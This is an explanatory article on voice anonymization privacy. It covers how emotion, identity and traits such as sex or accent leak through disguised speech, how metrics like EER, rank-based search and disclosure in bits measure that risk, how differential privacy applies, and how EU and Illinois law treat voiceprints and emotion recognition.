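The VoicePrivacy emotion scores all come from recognizers that were not trained on anonymized speech. Some of the apparent loss of emotion may therefore only reflect unfamiliar sound quality. A UAR near chance doesn't show that a system hides the speaker's emotion, and it may understate how useful the output is to a company willing to retrain its software.

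A cascade is more likely to hide the emotion in the voice, but the words can still express it. "I've been waiting three weeks and nobody has called me back" sounds like a complaint in any voice. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's tests, models that used only words judged how positive a speaker felt better than audio models did. Their UARs on two collections were 65% and 68%, compared with 60% and 48% for audio and 33% for chance. Audio was better for judging excitement. A transcript may therefore hide how worked up someone is and still reveal that they are unhappy.

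### Emotion as part of a profile

In *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?*, Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson (2026) argue that voice privacy should cover everything an attacker can infer about a speaker, including age, gender and accent. One reason is that hiding identity doesn't help when the listener already knows who is speaking. A manager who knows which employee is on a call could still use software to monitor that employee's mood.

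Their other reason is that several traits together can narrow down who an unknown speaker is. The traits don't have to be correct. If a classifier always labels one man's hoarse voice "angry", the label is wrong but still helps link his recordings. Rahman and colleagues warn that a system designed to preserve emotion may also preserve this kind of profile.

A person's mood is probably a poor identifier because it changes, but emotion embeddings are much more stable than moods. When Cai and colleagues plotted embeddings from ten audiobook readers, each reader's recordings clustered together, even though the models had been trained only to tell four emotions apart. A company that keeps emotion embeddings of its callers should therefore protect them as carefully as voiceprints.

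## What level of remaining risk counts as protection

Suppose a verifier has an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, so it recognizes the right person 95% of the time and wrongly matches 5% of strangers. If an attacker uses it to search recordings of N people for one voice, the expected number of false candidates is

false candidates = P_fa × (N − 1)

If a speaker verifier has an equal error rate (EER) of 5% on disguised voices, a search of one million people returns about 50,000 false matches. The right person is probably on the list, but any given match has only about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being correct. If the attacker already knows that the speaker belongs to a team of 20, the same verifier returns about one false match, and a match is correct about half the time. The disguise and the EER are the same in both searches, but only the people in the larger group have much protection.

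An attacker also doesn't have to use the threshold at which the EER is measured. *VoxGuard* compares two attacks on B5 with the same retrained verifier and 30 known recordings of each target. One averages the 30 embeddings, and the other uses the highest similarity to any single recording. Their EERs were 36.3% and 35.1%. At a stricter threshold that allowed one false match per 10,000 comparisons, the averaging attack found 0.18% of same-speaker pairs and the other found 18.8%. In a search of a million people, the second attack would return about 100 strangers and have nearly a one in five chance of including the target. These figures are rough, because the test had only about 50,000 different-speaker pairs and about five passed the strict threshold.

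### Searching by rank

An attacker with a list of suspects can skip the threshold and sort them by similarity. The cumulative match characteristic, or CMC, measures how often the right person appears among the top k:

CMC@k = (searches with the right speaker in the top k) / (all searches)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this measure to test five systems from a government research programme on disguising live speech. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests, which used 2,983 telephone recordings of 223 people. The attacker used ready-made recognition models to compare disguised recordings with original ones. The EERs in the table are averages over the two models used for the ranking.

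| System | EER | Right speaker first | Right speaker in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, from shuffled labels | – | 0.5% | 21.5% |
| PHORTRESS | 49.5% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| SHADOW | 44.2% | 0.9% | 11.4% |
| RASP | 37.6% | 3.0% | 24.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 35.9% | 3.0% | 24.8% |
| VOXLET | 33.8% | 12.3% | 45.1% |

VOXLET's EER is only two points below the baseline's, but the right speaker ranks first four times as often with VOXLET. Its top-50 rate of 45% is less serious than it sounds, because chance alone gives 21%. Judging from the chance figures, the attacker seems to have ranked all 2,983 original recordings, about 13 per person, so each speaker could be found through any of several recordings.

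Seo and colleagues conclude that all five systems leak identity. The evidence is clear for VOXLET but thin for PHORTRESS. PHORTRESS's top-50 rate is below chance, probably because the estimate of chance is too high. One person's recordings tend to lie close together, so the 50 nearest recordings may come from only 25 or so people. Shuffling the labels breaks up these groups, which raises the estimate. But the attacker never trained on disguised speech, and retrained attackers have lowered the EERs of many other systems.

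*Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026), NIST's next evaluation, covered four test sets, including English spoken by native speakers of Spanish and Hindi. The right speaker ranked first in 23% or 27% of searches on speech disguised by VOXLET, depending on the recognition model, and in about 1.5% with PHORTRESS. The test sets had between 60 and 223 speakers, so these rates aren't comparable with those from 2025. PHORTRESS also had a word error rate of 70%, compared with 24% for VOXLET, so few people would want to use it despite its stronger privacy.

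The remaining risk depends on the recordings as well as the system. On the same 76 people, RASP's EER rose from 26.3% for speech sampled at 16 kHz to 45.3% at 8 kHz, while its word error rate doubled. Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* that such a score describes one combination of anonymizer, dataset and attacker, rather than a fixed property of the anonymizer.

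### Scoring leaks of sex, age and accent

A system can hide which person is speaking and still reveal what kind of person it is. Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, combine such leaks into one score:

score = 0.4 P_attribute + 0.4 P_association + 0.2 P_subgroup

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better for the speaker. The first part depends on how well a ready-made classifier predicts each trait:

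P_attribute = 1 − average of (AUC − 0.5) / 0.5

An AUC of 0.5 (equivalent to guessing) or lower counts as no leak. The second part measures how much the predicted labels reveal about the true ones. The third part lowers the score if some group, such as adult men, has much less protection than others.

The next table gives the 2026 results. The overall score covers sex and age.

| Speech | Overall score | Sex AUC | Age AUC | Accent AUC |
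|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| SHADOW | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| RASP | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| VOXLET | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PHORTRESS | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

SHADOW was second best at hiding individuals in the search test, but its output reveals the speaker's sex almost as clearly as undisguised speech does. Age predictions were close to guessing for every system, but age was also hard to predict from the original speech. The accent results are less certain because the accent groups came from different recording collections, and differences in sound quality could have affected the classifier.

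The two NIST evaluations gave very different results for some systems. In 2025, the sex AUC was 0.54 for SHADOW and 0.51 for RASP, which would mean that both hid sex almost completely. SHADOW's overall score on the same 223 people was 0.87 in 2025 and 0.54 in 2026, so different speakers can't explain the difference. The systems or the scoring may have changed in between. Until someone explains it, it isn't safe to claim that either system hides a speaker's sex.

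### Counting the leak in bits

Similarity rank disclosure, the measure that Bäckström and colleagues used to compare pitch, speech sounds and wording, turns search results into bits. Researchers rank N known speakers by similarity to each test recording and note the true speaker's position. If the true speaker comes k-th in a share pₖ of the searches, the disclosure at that rank and the average disclosure are

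dₖ = log₂(N pₖ)  D = Σ pₖ log₂(N pₖ)

With random guessing, the true speaker has probability 1/N of landing at each rank, and both quantities are zero. If there are 40 candidates and the true speaker comes first half the time, then d₁ = log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, out of the 5.3 bits needed to pick one person from 40.

This measure can be applied to embeddings of both original and disguised recordings. For ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of 1,251 undisguised VoxCeleb speakers, the average disclosure was 9.97 bits out of a possible 10.3. Average disclosure is far lower for weaker cues, but Bäckström and colleagues' models of individual speakers suggest that a few people are almost perfectly identifiable even from their pitch.

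In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues applied the measure to seven systems from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. They used 40 LibriSpeech speakers, so guessing would rank the correct speaker first 2.5% of the time. They retrained the verifier on each system's output.

| System | EER | Right speaker first | Average disclosure | Largest disclosure |
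|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% | 0.52 bits | 2.35 bits |
| B4 | 30.3% | 12.4% | 0.26 bits | 2.30 bits |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% | 0.14 bits | 1.60 bits |
| T12-5 | 33.2% | 5.4% | 0.11 bits | 1.32 bits |
| T25-1 | 39.8% | 4.9% | 0.05 bits | 0.96 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 3.12 bits | 4.79 bits |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.03 bits | 0.88 bits |

T10-2 and T8-5 have practically the same EER, but the attacker identifies 69% of speakers with T10-2 and 5% with T8-5. The 69% is higher than the 57% that an ordinary verifier achieved on undisguised speech. Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2's enrollment recordings, which should be disguised, still have the original voices. The challenge compares enrollment recordings with trial recordings, so a mismatch between the two would raise the EER. Chandra and colleagues pooled them, which would let the attacker match one undisguised recording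 with another.

If they are right, the 69% doesn't measure how well T10-2 disguises voices either, because some of the speech wasn't disguised. The better evidence against T10-2 is still the later attack that lowered its EER to 7.0% in the standard comparison.

Ranks ignore how confident the attacker is. A suspect who comes first by a hair counts the same as one who comes first by a mile. Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026), in *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure*, instead convert the similarity scores for a single recording into a probability for each candidate. If N candidates are equally likely beforehand, and the attacker gives the true speaker i a probability P(i | scores) afterwards, the gain in bits is

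gain = log₂[N · P(i | scores)]

The probabilities can come from likelihood ratios. Let rⱼ be how many times likelier candidate j's score is if j is the speaker than if j is not. Treating the scores as independent,

P(i | scores) = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

With 40 equally likely candidates, a likelihood ratio of 2 for the true speaker and 1 for everyone else raises the true speaker's probability from 2.5% to 2/41, or 4.9%, a gain of 0.96 bits.

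Šterns and colleagues found that systems with EERs of 48% could disclose up to 1 bit in a single utterance, enough to double the attacker's chance of picking the right person. That chance rises from 5% to 10% in a team of 20, and from one in a million to one in 500,000 among a million people, which is still very good protection. One bit is the worst case, not the average, but an attacker with several linked recordings may gain more.

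### Noise with a guarantee

All these measures describe attacks that somebody has run. Differential privacy limits every possible attack by adding randomness to the data. A system A satisfies the local version, in which each person's data is randomized before release, if for any two recordings x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

Pr[A(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ O]

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks Anna and Ben are equally likely to have made a recording. With ε = 1, seeing the output can raise the attacker's estimate for either person to at most e/(1 + e), or 73%. With ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

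*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) describes a voice converter built like B1 that adds this kind of noise to the pitch curve and the speech-recognition features. The network that extracts each of them has an internal layer that adds random numbers from a Laplace distribution with scale

b = Δ/ε

where Δ is the largest possible difference between the features of any two inputs. The networks train with the noise switched on, so they learn to encode pitch and speech sounds in a way that survives it. The speaker embedding needs no noise because the system replaces it with one drawn at random from a public pool, without reference to the original recording. Nothing that happens later, including synthesis or a cleverer attack, can weaken the guarantee.

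The researchers first attacked the features without turning them back into audio. Classifiers identified the speaker among 921 with 97% accuracy from ordinary speech-recognition features and 37% from pitch. Adding noise at ε = 1 cut these accuracies to 14% and 5%. On synthesized speech, the EER rose from 15% to 30%, while the word error rate of a recognizer trained and tested on the disguised speech rose from 5% to 7%. That is a good trade-off, at least against the attackers of 2022.

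However, the 14% can't be compatible with a budget of 1 for a whole recording. With N equally likely speakers, the definition implies

P(correct) ≤ e^ε / N

which is 0.3% for 921 speakers. The explanation, as Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, point out, is that the guarantee applies to each frame. Budgets add up, so 300 frames at ε = 1 have a combined budget of 300, and e³⁰⁰ is a number with 131 digits. The noise evidently helps in practice, but the formal guarantee for a sentence is empty. It doesn't cover the words at all, since the system is built to preserve them.

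Tsaprazlis and colleagues avoid the problem by spending the budget once per utterance or once per speaker. Their system is a cascade with a randomized speaker embedding. Their first method adds noise to the embedding, which has 2,048 entries. The average length of the noise is

average noise = 2,048 · Δ/ε

where Δ is now the largest distance between two embeddings. With ε = 1, the noise is about 2,000 times as long as the distance between the two most different voices, so the result is unlikely to resemble a voice. Getting the noise down to that distance takes a budget of about 2,000, which guarantees nothing useful.

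The second method picks a real donor's voice from a public pool. The probability of choosing each donor is proportional to exp(ε · s/4), where s is the donor's cosine similarity to the original speaker. With ε = 1, a donor with a similarity of 1 is only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of −1. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that this method needed a far smaller privacy budget (ε) than added noise to reach the same measured privacy.

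A donor voice picked entirely at random would reveal nothing about the original voice, so the only reason to use any privacy budget is to make the new voice resemble the original. As with any cascade, the transcript may still identify the speaker.

The term "differential privacy" alone is not evidence of protection. VOXLET, the weakest system in NIST's search tests, also adds differentially private noise. Buyers need to know the size of the privacy budget and whether it covers a frame, a recording or everything a person says.

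### The European tests of anonymity

If Tsaprazlis and colleagues' system assigns each speaker one donor for good, anyone can hear which recordings belong together, even if the donor reveals almost nothing about the speaker's own voice. That could be a legal problem in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, but data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology. A 2014 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities lists three risks to check:

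- Singling out means isolating one person's record in a dataset, even without learning the person's name.
- Linkability means connecting two records about the same person.
- Inference means deducing something about a person with significant probability, such as their age or health.

Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, turned the first two into measurements for speech. Most of them work for Nijta, a French company that sells voice anonymization. Their linkability score is the share of test recordings whose most similar candidate is the right person:

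linkability = P[s(xᵢ, eᵢ) > s(xᵢ, eⱼ) for every j ≠ i]

Here xᵢ is the embedding of a test recording by speaker i, eⱼ is the embedding of candidate j's known speech, and s is their similarity. On Common Voice recordings disguised with baseline B1, an attacker retrained on B1's output and given one test recording per speaker correctly linked 77% of speakers among 20 candidates and 21% among 10,000. The figures for undisguised speech were 82% and 35%. The EER stayed between roughly 10% and 20% throughout, so it barely reflected the effect of the number of candidates.

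For singling out, the attacker sets a similarity threshold and succeeds if exactly one person in the dataset exceeds it. A random rule that accepts each of N people with probability 1/N already succeeds with probability

N · (1/N) · (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

so only a higher rate is evidence of a leak. With one utterance per person, the rate for undisguised speech fell from 57% to 38% as the dataset grew. Ordinary recordings would therefore almost pass this test in a large dataset, although the linkability attack could still match a third of them to the right person among 10,000. A good singling-out score means little without a good linkability score.

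The French data protection authority, CNIL, validated this framework, which makes it a credible way to measure the risk, but the validation doesn't set an acceptable level. Vauquier and colleagues say that the limit depends on the use. The four EER categories of the VoicePrivacy Challenge, from 10% to 40%, don't set an acceptable level either, because Tomashenko and colleagues used them to rank systems, not to certify any as safe.

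Vauquier and colleagues leave inference out of their framework. They argue that speech analysis can extract only a few traits with limited accuracy, and that an attacker would need a table of those traits for all the candidates. That may be true of identifying someone from their traits, but inference also includes learning the traits themselves. NIST's ready-made classifier could detect the sex of most speakers disguised by SHADOW without such a table. The framework also assumes that the words contain no identifying details, which is often false for ordinary conversation.

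### When an embedding is biometric data

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Biometric data is personal data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A bank's voiceprint of a named customer is both. Because the bank uses it to identify the customer, it also falls into the special categories of data, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent.

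It is harder to say whether an embedding without a name is personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each has realistic means of identifying the person. A contractor who receives unlabelled speaker embeddings might argue that it has no such means. That argument is weak if the contractor can run the same model on public recordings of likely speakers and search for matches. The same applies to embeddings from emotion recognizers, which can also be used to tell speakers apart.

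The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that it allow unique identification. The Act's rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, can therefore apply even when the data can't uniquely identify the speaker. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally allowed, but operators must tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for law enforcement. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, with further duties that are being phased in.

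The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices apply this to call centres. A company may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking customers' anger. Since a call contains both voices, the company would have to keep the software from scoring its own staff. The guidelines also exclude emotion inferred from written text alone from the ban, because text isn't biometric data. A system that infers mood from a transcript may therefore be legal where inferring the same mood from the voice is banned.

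### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, along with fingerprints and scans of the face, hand, retina or iris. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs don't need to show any harm beyond the violation.

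An August 2026 lawsuit alleges that Walmart violated Illinois law in its handling of voiceprints. Under that law, a low re-identification rate is not a defence in itself, because a company that creates a voiceprint without consent can be liable even if nobody uses it to identify anyone. Disguising the speech afterwards would not remove that liability.
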